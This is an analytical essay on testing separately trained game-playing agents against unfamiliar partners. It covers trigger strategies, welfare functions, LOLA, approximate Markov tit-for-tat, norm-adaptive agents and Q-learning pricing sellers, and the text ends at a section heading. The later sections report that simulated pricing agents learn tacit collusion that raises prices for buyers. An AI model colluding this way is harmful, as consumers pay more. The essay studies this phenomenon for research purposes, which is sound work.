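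Stastny and colleagues state the limit as the smaller of a player's payoffs in the two equilibria, which is right when each agent brings the equilibrium that its own side prefers, as here. In general, though, the argument shows only that a player can get no more than it would in its partner's equilibrium, which may be the better one for it. Suppose the row agent starts with S but switches to B if its partner insists on it, and the column agent always chooses B. Each strategy is part of an equilibrium that favours the other side. The agents fail to coordinate in the first round and then both choose B forever, so at γ = 0.9 the row player averages 3.6, well above the smaller of its two equilibrium payoffs.

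The limit also restricts what a developer can achieve by making an agent more accommodating. Suppose the row agent starts with B but switches to S for good if its partner insists. Against a column agent that always chooses S, it loses one round and then earns 2 per round, which is close to the best possible. But its own training partner could now average 1.8 per round by insisting on S, up from the 1 it earned when both chose B. The accommodating agent is therefore no longer part of its original equilibrium, and partners can exploit it.

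### When each agent punishes the other's path

Punishment can turn a disagreement about shares into lasting conflict. Stastny and colleagues prove that two agents can each play an equilibrium strategy that is optimal under its own welfare function and still, from some round onwards, get no more than their minimax payoffs. In the proof, each agent follows its own path of play until its partner's actions differ from that path, then switches permanently to the action that most limits what the partner can earn. The agents never need to punish their training partners, so adding this rule doesn't change what they earn in training, and they are still in equilibrium there.

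The prisoner's dilemma illustrates the proof. The first agent comes from the two-round cycle described earlier, in which it cooperates in odd rounds and defects in even rounds while its partner always cooperates. The second agent comes from an arrangement in which both agents always cooperate. Each agent defects permanently if its partner departs from the expected path, and at γ = 0.9 both arrangements are equilibria.

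| Round | First agent | Second agent | Payoffs | How the agents' rules classify the round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cooperates | Cooperates | 3, 3 | Both paths prescribe this |
| 2 | Defects | Cooperates | 4, 0 | A normal turn for the first agent, a breach for the second |
| 3 | Cooperates | Defects | 0, 4 | A punishment for the second agent, a breach for the first |
| 4 onwards | Defects | Defects | 1, 1 | Both are punishing |

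The agents would average 3.5 and 3 per round with their own partners. When they play each other, they each get 1 per round from the fourth round on, and under each agent's rule, the other cheated first.

The general proof has to show that both agents will start punishing. Because their paths differ, one agent must eventually see an action that its path doesn't allow, and it begins to punish. This holds the second agent to its minimax payoff. If that payoff is less than the second agent earns in the equilibrium it prefers, it can't keep seeing its own path indefinitely, so it eventually starts punishing too. From then on, each agent gets at most its minimax payoff, because the other is punishing it and its own action is chosen only to hurt the other.

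When both players punish at once in the prisoner's dilemma, each gets exactly the most they could get against the other's harshest fixed action. In the asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky game, they do worse. The column player's harshest fixed action is S, which leaves the row player with at most 2. The row player's is B, which leaves the column player with at most 1. When both punish at once, the row player chooses B and the column player chooses S, so both get 0.

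The proposition proves that such strategies exist, but not that training will find them. Many agents will punish more mildly, which prevents permanent conflict but doesn't settle a disagreement about the path. Suppose the two agents in the table instead respond to any departure by defecting for six rounds and then restarting their paths. If either departs during the punishment, the six rounds start again. (Six rounds is the shortest punishment of this kind that keeps the two-round cycle stable at γ = 0.9.) The agents clash in rounds 2 and 3, defect together in rounds 4 to 9, cooperate in round 10, and clash again in round 11. Each agent's payoff averages about 1.44.

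### The same path with different triggers

Agents can also agree on the path and differ only in how they respond to departures from it. Three of the rules from the first section, grim trigger, tit-for-tat and win-stay-lose-shift, are each in equilibrium with their own copy in the prisoner's dilemma at γ = 0.9. If nobody makes a mistake, any two of them will cooperate forever. A cross-play grid would have a 3 in every cell, and a tester would conclude that the agents were compatible.

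Suppose one agent defects once by accident, perhaps because of a software fault or a delayed message. The table shows what happens next, with C for cooperation, D for defection, and the action and payoff of the agent that made the error listed first. The last column gives the averages if both agents keep making errors in 1% of rounds.

| Pairing | Play from the slip onwards | Long-run averages after one slip | With continuing 1% errors |
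|---|---|---|---|
| Win-stay, lose-shift with its copy | DC, DD, CC, CC, … | 3, 3 | 2.94, 2.94 |
| Tit-for-tat with its copy | DC, CD, DC, CD, … | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Grim trigger with its copy | DC, CD, DD, DD, … | 1, 1 | 1.02, 1.02 |
| Tit-for-tat with win-stay, lose-shift | DC, CD, DD, DC, … | 1.67, 1.67 | 2, 2 |
| Tit-for-tat with grim trigger | DC, CD, DD, DD, … | 1, 1 | 1.01, 1.05 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift with grim trigger | DC, DD, CD, DD, CD, … | 0.5, 2.5 | 0.53, 2.49 |

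In the three mixed pairings, the first few rounds depend on which agent slips, but the long-run averages don't.

Some of the damage occurs even between copies of the same strategy. *Tit-for-tat or win-stay, lose-shift?* (Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak, 2007) describes the inability to correct mistakes as one of tit-for-tat's two main weaknesses. Two win-stay, lose-shift agents recover from a mistaken defection because both defect in the next round, and mutual defection makes both return to cooperation.

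This recovery works only if the partner also returns to cooperation after mutual defection. Tit-for-tat defects again in the same round that win-stay, lose-shift goes back to cooperating, so the two agents enter a three-round loop. Both rules are forgiving by most standards, yet together they do worse after a slip than either does with its own copy.

The pairing with grim trigger is the most lopsided. After each round of mutual defection, win-stay, lose-shift cooperates and gets 0. It averages 0.5, half the minimax payoff it could secure by always defecting, but a frozen policy can't change. Grim trigger earns 2.5, compared with the 1 it gets after a slip when playing its own copy. Grim trigger's developer would still prefer uninterrupted cooperation, but has less reason to repair the mismatch than the other developer does.

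Testing agents against their own copies, even with errors, would therefore give a misleading ranking. *Evolution of direct reciprocity in group-structured populations* (Murase, Hilbe and Baek, 2022) lists all sixteen rules that choose a definite action from the previous round's outcome alone. When the benefit of cooperation is three times its cost, the paper's game is the one used here with 1 subtracted from every payoff. As errors become rare, the rate of cooperation between copies approaches 100% for win-stay, lose-shift, 50% for tit-for-tat, and zero for a one-round version of grim trigger. But that version of grim trigger earns more than win-stay, lose-shift when the two play each other.

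Trigger strategies can clash even if they differ only in the length of the punishment. Suppose two agents respond to any departure with mutual defection for a fixed number of rounds, and restart the count if anyone departs during the punishment. The first agent punishes for two rounds and the second for three. After a slip, they defect together for two rounds, and then the first agent returns to cooperation while the second defects once more. Under the first agent's rule, this defection is a new breach. Under the second agent's rule, the early cooperation is a departure from the punishment. Both restart their counts, and the cycle repeats every three rounds. The first agent averages 0.67 per round and the second averages 2. Without the restart clause, they would be cooperating again twelve rounds after the slip, but only because their counts happen to end in the same round.

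### How much errors cost over time

If each player errs in 1% of rounds, the chance of at least one error in a given round is 1 − 0.99², or about 2%, so the first error comes after about 50 rounds on average. A ten-round test would contain no errors 82% of the time, and a simulation in which agents carry out their strategies perfectly would never contain one.

How much this matters depends partly on what the discount factor represents. If γ = 0.9 is the chance of another round, games last ten rounds on average, and only about 17% contain a slip. If γ represents impatience in a relationship with no fixed end, a slip is practically certain.

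Later errors can restore cooperation as well as break it. *Chaos and unpredictability in evolution of cooperation in continuous time* (You, Kwon and colleagues, 2017) calculates how often each combination of actions occurs when errors continue. When tit-for-tat plays win-stay, lose-shift, each of the four combinations occurs a quarter of the time. Both strategies therefore average 2 in the game used here, instead of the 1.67 that follows a single error. With 1% errors, cooperation lasts about 50 rounds at a time and the loop lasts about 150, because only an error at the right moment in the loop restores cooperation.

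Making errors rarer doesn't raise this average. According to *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat* (2016), the time needed to escape such loops is inversely proportional to the error rate. If a developer cuts the error rate by a factor of ten, disputes will start a tenth as often and last ten times as long. The first dispute will still come later, which may be enough if the agents interact for only a few hundred rounds.

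Biologists have a possible answer to which trigger to use. *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift that outperforms tit-for-tat* (1993) reported that this rule did unexpectedly well in evolutionary simulations. Imhof and colleagues later analysed a large population of players who make occasional errors and tend to adopt strategies that earn more. When players could choose constant cooperation, constant defection, tit-for-tat or win-stay, lose-shift, the last took over whenever the benefit of cooperation was more than twice its cost, as it is here. But it succeeds largely because it does well with copies of itself once they are common. Agents from two developers do not go through a shared selection process, so neither can count on meeting a copy of itself.

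The result also depends on the players moving at the same time. Imhof and colleagues note that win-stay, lose-shift doesn't correct errors when players take turns. *Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints* finds that, when errors are possible in such games, every stable cooperative rule with a one-round memory must randomise after mutual defection. An agent trained with simultaneous moves could therefore fail to return to cooperation after an error in a market where firms act in turn.

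### Many ways back to cooperation

Better strategies exist for agents with longer memories, but there are a great many of them. Murase and Baek (2020), in *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity*, searched all of the roughly 18 quintillion deterministic strategies that depend on the last three rounds. They looked for strategies that return to cooperation with their own copies after rare errors, never earn less than their opponent in the long run, and out-earn an opponent that always cooperates. About 4.3 trillion met all three conditions.

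When two copies of one of these strategies meet and one defects by mistake, they return to cooperation through a fixed sequence of moves. Murase and Baek found 839 different sequences. The most common one is used by 21% of the strategies, and based on the proportions they report, two strategies picked at random would share a sequence at most about one time in ten.

One strategy, called CAPRI, stands out because people can state it in five rules: cooperate after mutual cooperation, accept punishment after a mistake, punish a defection once, recover when either player cooperates during mutual defection, and defect in every other case. Two agents using CAPRI return to cooperation two rounds after a mistake, the fastest recovery possible under the three conditions.

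Tit-for-tat punishes and forgives much as CAPRI does, but it doesn't accept punishment, so when the two meet, the outcome depends on which agent defects by mistake. If the CAPRI agent does, tit-for-tat punishes it once, the CAPRI agent accepts this, and cooperation resumes. If the tit-for-tat agent does, the CAPRI agent punishes it once and returns to cooperation, but tit-for-tat responds to the punishment by defecting. This falls under CAPRI's last rule, and from the fourth round after the mistake both agents defect in every round until another error occurs.

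### What to inspect in an agent

A developer who wants to know how an agent will fare with unfamiliar partners should first examine its path in records of self-play, which show how the agents divide the gains and, if they take turns, in what order. The developer can then pair the agent with partners that follow different but defensible paths, such as the two-round cycle, to see which ones it treats as a breach.

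To find out what triggers an agent's retaliation, the tester has to cause a departure from cooperation. Observing only the next round isn't enough, because grim trigger, tit-for-tat and win-stay/lose-shift all defect in the round after a partner defects. Testing the agent against partners that follow a fixed script can distinguish these strategies.

| Partner's script | Tit-for-tat | Win-stay, lose-shift | Grim trigger |
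|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | Always cooperates | Always cooperates | Always cooperates |
| Defects once, then always cooperates | Defects once | Defects forever | Defects forever |
| Defects twice in a row, then always cooperates | Defects twice | Defects once | Defects forever |

A tester who used only the middle script would mistake win-stay, lose-shift for grim trigger. Under that script, win-stay, lose-shift keeps defecting because it earns 4 per round from a partner that never responds. But when the partner defects twice in a row, it returns to cooperation sooner than tit-for-tat does. How long an agent punishes may therefore depend on how the partner behaves during the punishment, so a tester needs several scripts to measure it.

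Another useful test is to force the agent to defect once and then have the partner punish it. Some agents accept the punishment, and others retaliate, as tit-for-tat does. A further test is to have both players defect for several rounds before the partner offers to cooperate. Agents that learned by trial and reward may have seen few of these situations in training, and some learned pricing policies cooperate on their usual path but fail once play leaves it.

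*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) uses a similar method on language models, pairing them with thirteen scripted strategies in cooperation games. The strategies include the three rules in the table and a generous tit-for-tat that forgives 10% of defections. Every model faces the same scripts, so differences in the results come from the models, not from partners adapting to them.

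In *From Apology to Action*, Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026) told pairs of models how the last round of a prisoner's dilemma had ended. Each model decided whether to apologise and saw the other's decision before choosing its next action. Each pair consisted of two copies of the same model (Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Mistral Large 3), and they ran each combination of conditions ten times. In one experiment, a model could also take on part of the other's penalty as compensation. When one side had defected and a model offered compensation with its apology, mutual cooperation followed in the GPT-5.5 and Gemini pairs but not in the Claude or Mistral pairs. Mistral also apologised after being exploited and then continued to defect, even when its opponent cooperated.

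A tester should therefore record what an agent does after a breach and not rely on what it says. Setting the outcome directly is a quick way to find a trigger, even in situations that would rarely arise in normal play. But Ufeoshi and colleagues gave the models at most two rounds of history and recorded one further action, which isn't enough to measure how long a punishment lasts. Since every model played only its own copy, the experiment also doesn't show whether GPT-5.5 and Gemini would be able to repair cooperation with each other.

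## Testing agents trained on different ideas of a fair share

Scripted partners are useful for examining one agent at a time, but to find out whether two developers' agents will clash, a tester has to let separately trained agents play each other. Stastny and colleagues ran an early test of this kind in games where the players prefer different equilibria.

### How to run a cross-play test

The test uses the cross-play method from the first section, in which frozen agents from separate runs exchange partners. To study disagreements about fairness, the tester trains some pairs with the same welfare function and others with different ones, and reports exchanges between pairs with matching functions separately from exchanges between pairs with different functions. The tester then compares each agent's payoff with its new partner to its payoff in its original pair.

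Before the exchange, the tester should exclude pairs that haven't learned to play the game, because their incompetence could be mistaken for conflict. Wolski and colleagues excluded weak versions for this reason. In a bargaining game, the tester should drop only agents that play badly, because dropping those that settled on an unexpected division would remove some of the disagreement the test is meant to find.

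Eight runs provide 56 cross-run pairings, but the results are not independent, because each run takes part in 14 pairings. In one version that Wolski and colleagues tested, three of the eight runs were noticeably weaker than the others. If every run plays every other, those three take part in 36 pairings. Wolski and colleagues therefore used each run in only one pairing to estimate the error in a version's average. They also found that cross-play scores tend to form clusters, so a test with few runs may miss a cluster.

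Wolski and colleagues averaged each pair's results across the two seatings, which makes sense when both players receive the same reward. In a bargaining game, the tester should report the two results separately, because a pair may cooperate in one seating and fail in the other.

### A score that accepts several ideas of fairness

Payoffs in different games are on different scales, so the tester also needs a common measure of success. Using the sum of payoffs would build one idea of fairness into the test. In the asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky game, for example, the players get 5 in total if they always both choose B and 4 if they always both choose S, so two agents that coordinated perfectly on S would look like a partial failure.

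The normalised score that Stastny and colleagues use accepts any of several welfare functions. For each function w in a chosen set, the tester computes

(w(outcome) − w(failure)) / (highest attainable w − w(failure)),

where "failure" is the outcome when cooperation breaks down completely. The score is the largest of these values. An outcome scores 1 if it is the best possible under at least one function in the set. The table applies this to the asymmetric game, with a set containing the sum of payoffs and the smallest payoff.

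| Outcome | Payoffs | Judged by the sum | Judged by the smallest payoff | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always share B | 4, 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Always share S | 2, 2 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Fair coin between B and S | 3, 1.5 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Share B, share S and clash equally often | 2, 1 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Always clash | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The fourth row shows the upper limit from the previous section. Two agents that each start with the equilibrium their own side prefers can score at most 0.6.

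The score still depends on which functions the tester includes. If the set also contained the product of payoffs, the fair coin would score 1. The score also does not show which player gave way. The first two outcomes both score 1, although the column player gets twice as much in the second, so a tester should report each player's payoff as well.

### LOLA: anticipating how the partner learns

Stastny and colleagues trained their agents with two algorithms. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) introduced the first, LOLA. Ordinary reinforcement learning treats the partner as a fixed part of the environment, and in the repeated prisoner's dilemma two ordinary learners usually end up defecting. LOLA takes into account how an agent's own policy affects what its partner learns.

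Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the numbers that define the two agents' policies, and let V₁ and V₂ be the agents' expected payoffs. LOLA assumes that the partner is about to take one ordinary learning step of size η, in the direction that raises V₂ fastest. It then adjusts θ₁ to improve the agent's payoff after that step. To a first approximation, the adjustment is

δ∇₁V₁ + δη(∇₂V₁)ᵀ∇₁∇₂V₂,

where δ is the agent's own step size, and ∇₁ and ∇₂ are gradients with respect to θ₁ and θ₂. The first term is ordinary learning. In the second, ∇₂V₁ measures how the agent's payoff depends on its partner's policy, and ∇₁∇₂V₂ measures how the agent's own policy alters the direction in which the partner learns. An agent can therefore learn to reward cooperation because this teaches its partner to cooperate. Foerster and colleagues found that pairs of LOLA agents learned to play tit-for-tat in the repeated prisoner's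 dilemma.

LOLA's assumption about its partner is wrong whenever the partner also uses LOLA. *COLA* (2022) describes this as an inconsistency and notes that LOLA can move agents away from stable outcomes. Shcherbinin and colleagues show that a similar correction can make training settle slightly away from an equilibrium, and they suggest phasing out the correction late in training. A pair of LOLA agents may therefore be only approximately in equilibrium.

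LOLA also operates only during training. In the two matrix games (those with a single payoff table), Stastny and colleagues' frozen policies reacted to the previous round's actions and could no longer adjust for a partner's learning. LOLA doesn't take a welfare function as an input either, so Stastny and colleagues sorted the trained pairs by how each pair had divided the payoffs.

### Approximate Markov tit-for-tat

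The second algorithm comes from *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2017). It extends tit-for-tat to Markov games, in which the situation changes as the players act and cooperating may take a long sequence of moves. The developer first trains a cooperative policy, by rewarding both agents with the sum of their payoffs, and a defecting policy, by rewarding each agent with only its own payoff. During play, the agent switches between the two policies as follows.

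1. It compares its partner's action with the one that the cooperative policy would have chosen, and estimates how much the partner gained from the difference. This gain is called the debit.
2. It adds the debit to a running balance and continues to cooperate while the balance is below a threshold.
3. When the balance passes the threshold, it calculates how many rounds of defection would cost the partner more than a chosen multiple of the gain, and defects for that long.
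4. It resets the balance to zero and goes back to cooperating.

In the prisoner's dilemma used here, a single defection against a cooperator has a debit of 1, and the partner loses 2 in each round of mutual defection. If the partner's total loss from punishment must exceed three times the debit, the punishment lasts two rounds, ignoring discounting.

This punishment trigger depends on what the partner gained, not on its exact moves. Lerer and Peysakhovich show why this matters in the Coin Game, where two players move around a grid collecting coins in two colours. A player earns 1 point for any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2. Their combined score is highest when each player takes only its own colour. Two agents that always followed the cooperative policy averaged 68 points each, and two using approximate Markov tit-for-tat averaged 63. Two agents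 that switched permanently to defection after any unexpected move averaged only 2, the same as two selfish agents. There are often several equally good routes to a coin, and these agents treated harmless differences in route as defection.

Lerer and Peysakhovich assumed that all cooperative policies are compatible and divide the gains in the same way. They recognised that without this assumption the agents would also have to agree on how to divide the gains, and left that problem to future work.

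Stastny and colleagues let the cooperative policy maximise any chosen welfare function. They used the sum of payoffs and an inequity-averse function, which subtracts from that sum a penalty for the gap between the players' recent rewards. They also replaced the defecting policy with one that minimises the partner's reward. They calculated the debit from immediate rewards because long simulations had led agents to detect defections that hadn't happened.

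### What happened when the agents changed partners

The experiment used four games. Two were the repeated prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game, which put the players in symmetric positions. The third was a repeated, asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky game, where nobody can gain by defecting and the only difficulty is choosing between B and S.

The fourth game, the asymmetric bargaining Coin Game, combines both problems. A Cooperation coin and a Disagreement coin appear on a grid at the same time. The players can collect the Cooperation coin only by moving onto it together, and one of them gains more from it than the other. Only the player whose colour matches the Disagreement coin can collect it. The players' total payoff is highest if they always go for the Cooperation coin. Under a welfare function that penalises inequality, the player who gains less may sometimes take a Disagreement coin as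 compensation.

| Game | Can a player gain by defecting? | Do the players' positions differ? | Cooperation after the exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Yes | No | Usually survives |
| Coin Game | Yes | No | Usually survives |
| Asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky | No | Yes | Slightly weaker with the same welfare function, much weaker with different ones |
| Asymmetric bargaining Coin Game | Yes | Yes | Slightly weaker with the same welfare function, much weaker with different ones |

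When agents trained with LOLA changed partners, every pair still cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma, but many of the new pairs failed to coordinate in the other matrix game, Bach or Stravinsky. Every original pair in that game had reached an efficient outcome, though not the same one in every run. Ordinary variation between runs was enough to cause the coordination failures, since nobody had told the agents which division to prefer.

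The last row of the table mainly reflects approximate Markov tit-for-tat. In that row's game, LOLA nearly always produced fairly equal divisions, and Stastny and colleagues labelled the runs slightly closer to the highest total payoff "utilitarian" for the comparison. Because the runs differed so little, pairing agents from different groups did little extra damage.

The tit-for-tat agents failed for different reasons in the two asymmetric games. Suppose that in Bach or Stravinsky the row agent always chooses B and its partner always chooses S. The partner earns 0 instead of the 1 it would get by choosing B, so its debit is −1. The balance never reaches the threshold for punishment, and the row agent has no other way to respond, so the two never coordinate. In the bargaining Coin Game, the agents instead classified some of their partners' attempts to reach a fair division as defection and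 punished them.

### Checking for disagreement before punishing

To address both problems, Stastny and colleagues propose norm-adaptive agents, which can follow more than one norm. Their version of approximate Markov tit-for-tat has a set of acceptable welfare functions and starts with one. If the partner's behaviour fits a different function in the set, the agent picks again at random from the set. It punishes apparent defection only when no acceptable function explains the behaviour.

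In Bach or Stravinsky, these agents failed to coordinate only when their sets had no function in common. The table gives the normalised scores for pairs of agents from separate runs in the bargaining Coin Game.

| First agent accepts | Second accepts only the sum | Second accepts only the inequity-averse function | Second accepts both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the sum | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Only the inequity-averse function | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
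| Both | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

When the first agent accepted only the sum and the second only the inequity-averse function, cooperation almost completely broke down, with a score of 0.12. Having just one agent accept both functions restored most of the cooperation. The score rose to 0.69 when that was the second agent and to 0.91 when it was the first.

With the functions swapped, two inflexible agents scored 0.92. Averaging the two seatings would give 0.52, which matches neither result. Stastny and colleagues don't explain the difference, but the reason may be that the second player gains less from the Cooperation coin. An inequity-averse agent in that seat would take Disagreement coins as compensation, and a partner trained on the sum would punish it. An agent trained on the sum would never claim compensation in that seat, so its inequity-averse partner would have nothing to punish.

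Flexibility didn't always help. Making the first agent flexible in the pairing that scored 0.92 lowered the score to 0.85, although Stastny and colleagues argue that adding acceptable functions should leave neither player worse off. The drop may be noise, since they give no error estimates for these scores.

### Why flexible agents can be exploited

A flexible agent that meets an inflexible one ends up following the inflexible agent's welfare function. This gives developers a reason to make their own agents less flexible. Suppose two agents in Bach or Stravinsky both accept B and S, and both pick again at random whenever their choices differ. If both always switched after a clash, they would clash again. The table shows the effect of favouring one option.

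| Row agent's chance of picking B | Column agent's chance of picking S | Average number of clashes before they agree | Average payoffs once they agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 1 | 3, 1.5 |
| 90% | 50% | 1 | 3.8, 1.1 |
| 100% | 50% | 1 | 4, 1 |
| 90% | 90% | 4.6 | 3, 1.5 |
| 100% | 100% | They never agree | None |

If its partner picks evenly between B and S, the row agent can insist on B without causing extra clashes, so its developer has an incentive to favour B. The column agent's developer has the same incentive to favour S. If both developers do so moderately, the agents divide the gains as before but take longer to agree, and if neither agent ever yields, they get nothing.

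Stastny and colleagues argue that this trade-off follows from the payoff limit in the previous section, and that it is unavoidable even if the agents can communicate.

More recent experiments have found the same weakness in agents that adapt by learning. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained an agent against randomly chosen fixed strategies in a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. It learned to work out a partner's strategy during the game and play the best response. They then fixed its parameters and trained a second agent solely against it. The second agent learned to get a larger share of the rewards by steering the first into cooperating on unequal terms. When two such exploiters trained together, they moved towards mutual cooperation, but agents from different developers may not train together before they meet.

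Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, measured how much an adaptable agent can lose. They developed DUOS, an agent that updates its policy after each match using a rule learned in training. DUOS played a series of prisoner's dilemma matches against an ordinary learner, with a payoff of 5 for defecting against a cooperator. By the end, the ordinary learner was cooperating in 92.9% of rounds and DUOS in only 16.4%. Over the whole series, DUOS averaged 3.96 per round and the learner 0.90, less than the 1 it could have guaranteed itself by always defecting. Lee and colleagues also replayed each series with DUOS using its final policy throughout. The learner then cooperated in only 14.1% of rounds, so its earlier cooperation had depended on how DUOS changed its policy over the series.

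### Limits of the 2021 experiment

Stastny and colleagues assumed that each agent knew its partner's rewards. LOLA needs this information during training, and approximate Markov tit-for-tat also needs it during play to calculate the debit. Companies may not want to reveal their agents' goals, and may gain by misrepresenting them.

The researchers also chose the acceptable welfare functions by hand and wrote the procedure for switching between them. A partner that follows a reasonable function outside that set can still look like a defector. Agents may also disagree about things a set of welfare functions can't represent, such as the facts of their situation.

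Stastny and colleagues also discarded some runs. In Bach or Stravinsky, they left out agents that were trained to maximise the sum but learned the equal division instead. In the bargaining Coin Game, they left out LOLA runs in which neither agent learned to pick up coins. They chose training settings that gave the best results in self-play. A developer could filter its own agents in a similar way, since both faults are visible in self-play. Without such filtering, two developers who agreed to maximise the sum might still deploy agents that expect different divisions, so the results for matching welfare functions are probably somewhat optimistic.

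All four games were small, with two players and either a single payoff table or a simple grid. The experiment shows that this kind of failure can happen, but the scores don't show how often it would happen in a real market.

### Later tests between different training methods

The cooperation that survived in the prisoner's dilemma was between agents trained with the same algorithm. Lee and colleagues also held a tournament between nine methods. Each pair played many series of 50 matches, with 20 rounds per match. Several of the methods kept learning between matches.

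DUOS agents averaged 2.93 per round with one another, out of 3 for constant cooperation, and agents from different training runs cooperated about as well as exact copies. Pairings between different methods did much worse. Both agents averaged more than 2 in only 3 of the 36, and all three included a version of LOLA. Mismatched equilibria don't explain all of this, because several of the methods cooperated poorly even with their own copies. The DUOS results are better evidence of a mismatch, because DUOS agents cooperate almost perfectly with one another but averaged only 1.73 against M-FOS, a method that learns to steer a learning partner, and 1.28 against a descendant of LOLA.

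The tournament also included Chicken, where the players prefer different equilibria, and the stag hunt, where they agree on the best one. In this version of Chicken, a player that yields to an insistent partner gets 1 and the partner gets 4. If both insist, both get 0. M-FOS and SHAPER, a related method, averaged 0.06 and 0.26 against each other, although either could have earned about 1 by yielding. Lee and colleagues suggest that both had trained only with ordinary learners, which do yield, and so had learned mainly to exploit them. In the stag hunt, the two methods averaged 3.97 each out of a possible 4.

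Language models can also fail to cooperate when they change partners. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that larger models always cooperated in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, both with copies of themselves and with one another. When paired with a model of 8 billion parameters that tended to defect, they all ended up in mutual defection, which is also an equilibrium of this game. Testing the larger models only against copies of themselves would not have revealed that their cooperation depended on their partner.

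Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, trained language models to cooperate without being exploited. LOLA is impractical for large models because its computation grows with the square of the number of parameters, so they used Advantage Alignment, a successor that needs less computation. The resulting agents cooperated with agents trained separately to maximise the sum of rewards, but Piche and colleagues did not pair agents from different Advantage Alignment runs. In one of their games, the players divide hats, books and balls that they value differently, but the full collection is always worth the same to both. Chicken and the stag hunt are symmetric too, so these later experiments leave out the unequal positions that caused the disagreement in 2021.

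## Testing pricing agents with partners from other training runs

Economists have run larger cross-play tests on simulated sellers that learn to set prices. These sellers often learn to keep prices high together, and several studies have checked whether prices stay high when a seller is paired with a partner from another training run.

Tacit collusion means keeping prices above the competitive level without an explicit agreement. It is a form of cooperation in which sellers give up the quick profit from undercutting each other and both earn more as a result. Buyers pay the higher prices, so they benefit when sellers fail to cooperate with unfamiliar partners. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2025) reviews evidence that tacit collusion matters outside simulations. In German towns with two competing petrol stations, margins rose 28% when both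 adopted pricing software, while prices at local monopolies did not change.

### A market with two sellers

Most of the studies use the same simulated market. Two sellers offer similar products and choose their prices at the same time in every round. A buyer can choose either product or neither. If the sellers charge p₁ and p₂, the first one's share of the buyers is

q₁ = e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / (e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1).

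Each unit costs 1 to make, so the first seller's profit is (p₁ − 1)q₁. In the stage-game equilibrium, both sellers charge about 1.473, the competitive price. A monopolist that owned both products would charge about 1.925 for each. If the sellers could choose only between these two prices, they would face a prisoner's dilemma.

| | Other charges 1.925 | Other charges 1.473 |
|---|---|---|
| **Charge 1.925** | 0.34, 0.34 | 0.12, 0.37 |
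| **Charge 1.473** | 0.37, 0.12 | 0.22, 0.22 |

With more prices to choose from, the best reply to a rival charging 1.925 is about 1.66, which earns 0.41. Grim trigger can therefore sustain the monopoly price when the discount factor γ is above roughly 0.4, and the simulated sellers use γ = 0.95. At the monopoly price, 73% of consumers buy one of the products, compared with 94% at the competitive price.

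The collusion index measures how far a pair of sellers has moved from competition towards monopoly:

(observed value − competitive value) / (monopoly value − competitive value).

The collusion index is 0 at the competitive level and 1 at the monopoly level. Some researchers calculate it from profits and others from prices, and the two versions can differ. If both sellers charge 1.775, the index is 0.67 for prices but 0.87 for profits. A high index doesn't show why prices are high. The sellers may be deterring each other from undercutting, or they may not have discovered that undercutting pays.

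### How the sellers learn

The sellers use tabular Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. Each chooses among 15 prices based only on the two prices charged in the last round, so there are 15 × 15 = 225 possible states. A seller's table has 3,375 cells, one for every combination of state and price. Each cell holds an estimate of the long-run profit from charging that price in that state.

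In each round, a seller usually charges the price with the highest estimate for the current state. It then updates the cell for the state s and price a it has just used:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α)Q(s, a) + α[profit + γ max Q(s′, a′)],

where s′ is the next state, the maximum is over the prices a′ available there, and α is the learning rate, typically 0.15.

The seller sometimes picks a price at random to learn about other prices. The probability of doing so in round t is ε = e^(−βt), which falls as training goes on. With a typical β of 0.000004, this probability is 67% after 100,000 rounds and 2% after a million.

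### The first rematching experiment

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) trained 1,000 pairs of these sellers and found that they gained an average of 85% of the extra profit available from full collusion. The two sellers in each pair were identical at the start, but different pairs settled on different arrangements. In 28% of pairs both sellers charged the same constant price, in 37% they charged different constant prices, and in the rest they cycled through several prices.

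To test whether the sellers punished undercutting, Calvano and colleagues forced one seller in each trained pair to undercut the other for a single round. The other seller responded by cutting its own price, and both usually returned to their earlier prices within five to seven rounds. In more than 95% of cases, the forced seller lost more in this price war than it had gained by undercutting. Calvano and colleagues concluded that the sellers had learned to punish undercutting and then return to cooperation.

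Calvano and colleagues also found much less collusion among sellers that gave little weight to future profits. At γ = 0.35 the index was only 0.16, as one would expect if the threat of punishment was holding prices up. But the index rose slightly when γ fell further, which they think happened because changing γ also changes how fast the sellers learn.

Calvano and colleagues then matched the trained sellers with new partners. The sellers continued to learn but no longer tried random prices. The profit index fell from 0.85 to about 0.20, and they concluded that coordination was "almost completely pair-specific". Even 0.20 may overstate how much cooperation survived, because the exact competitive price was not among the 15 options and two sellers charging the next price up would score about 0.12.

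The new pairs gradually learned to collude again in less than a tenth of the original training time, although their final index was somewhat lower. Relearning still took tens of thousands of rounds. A firm that changed its price every hour would need more than four and a half years to complete 40,000 rounds.

### Frozen sellers with new partners

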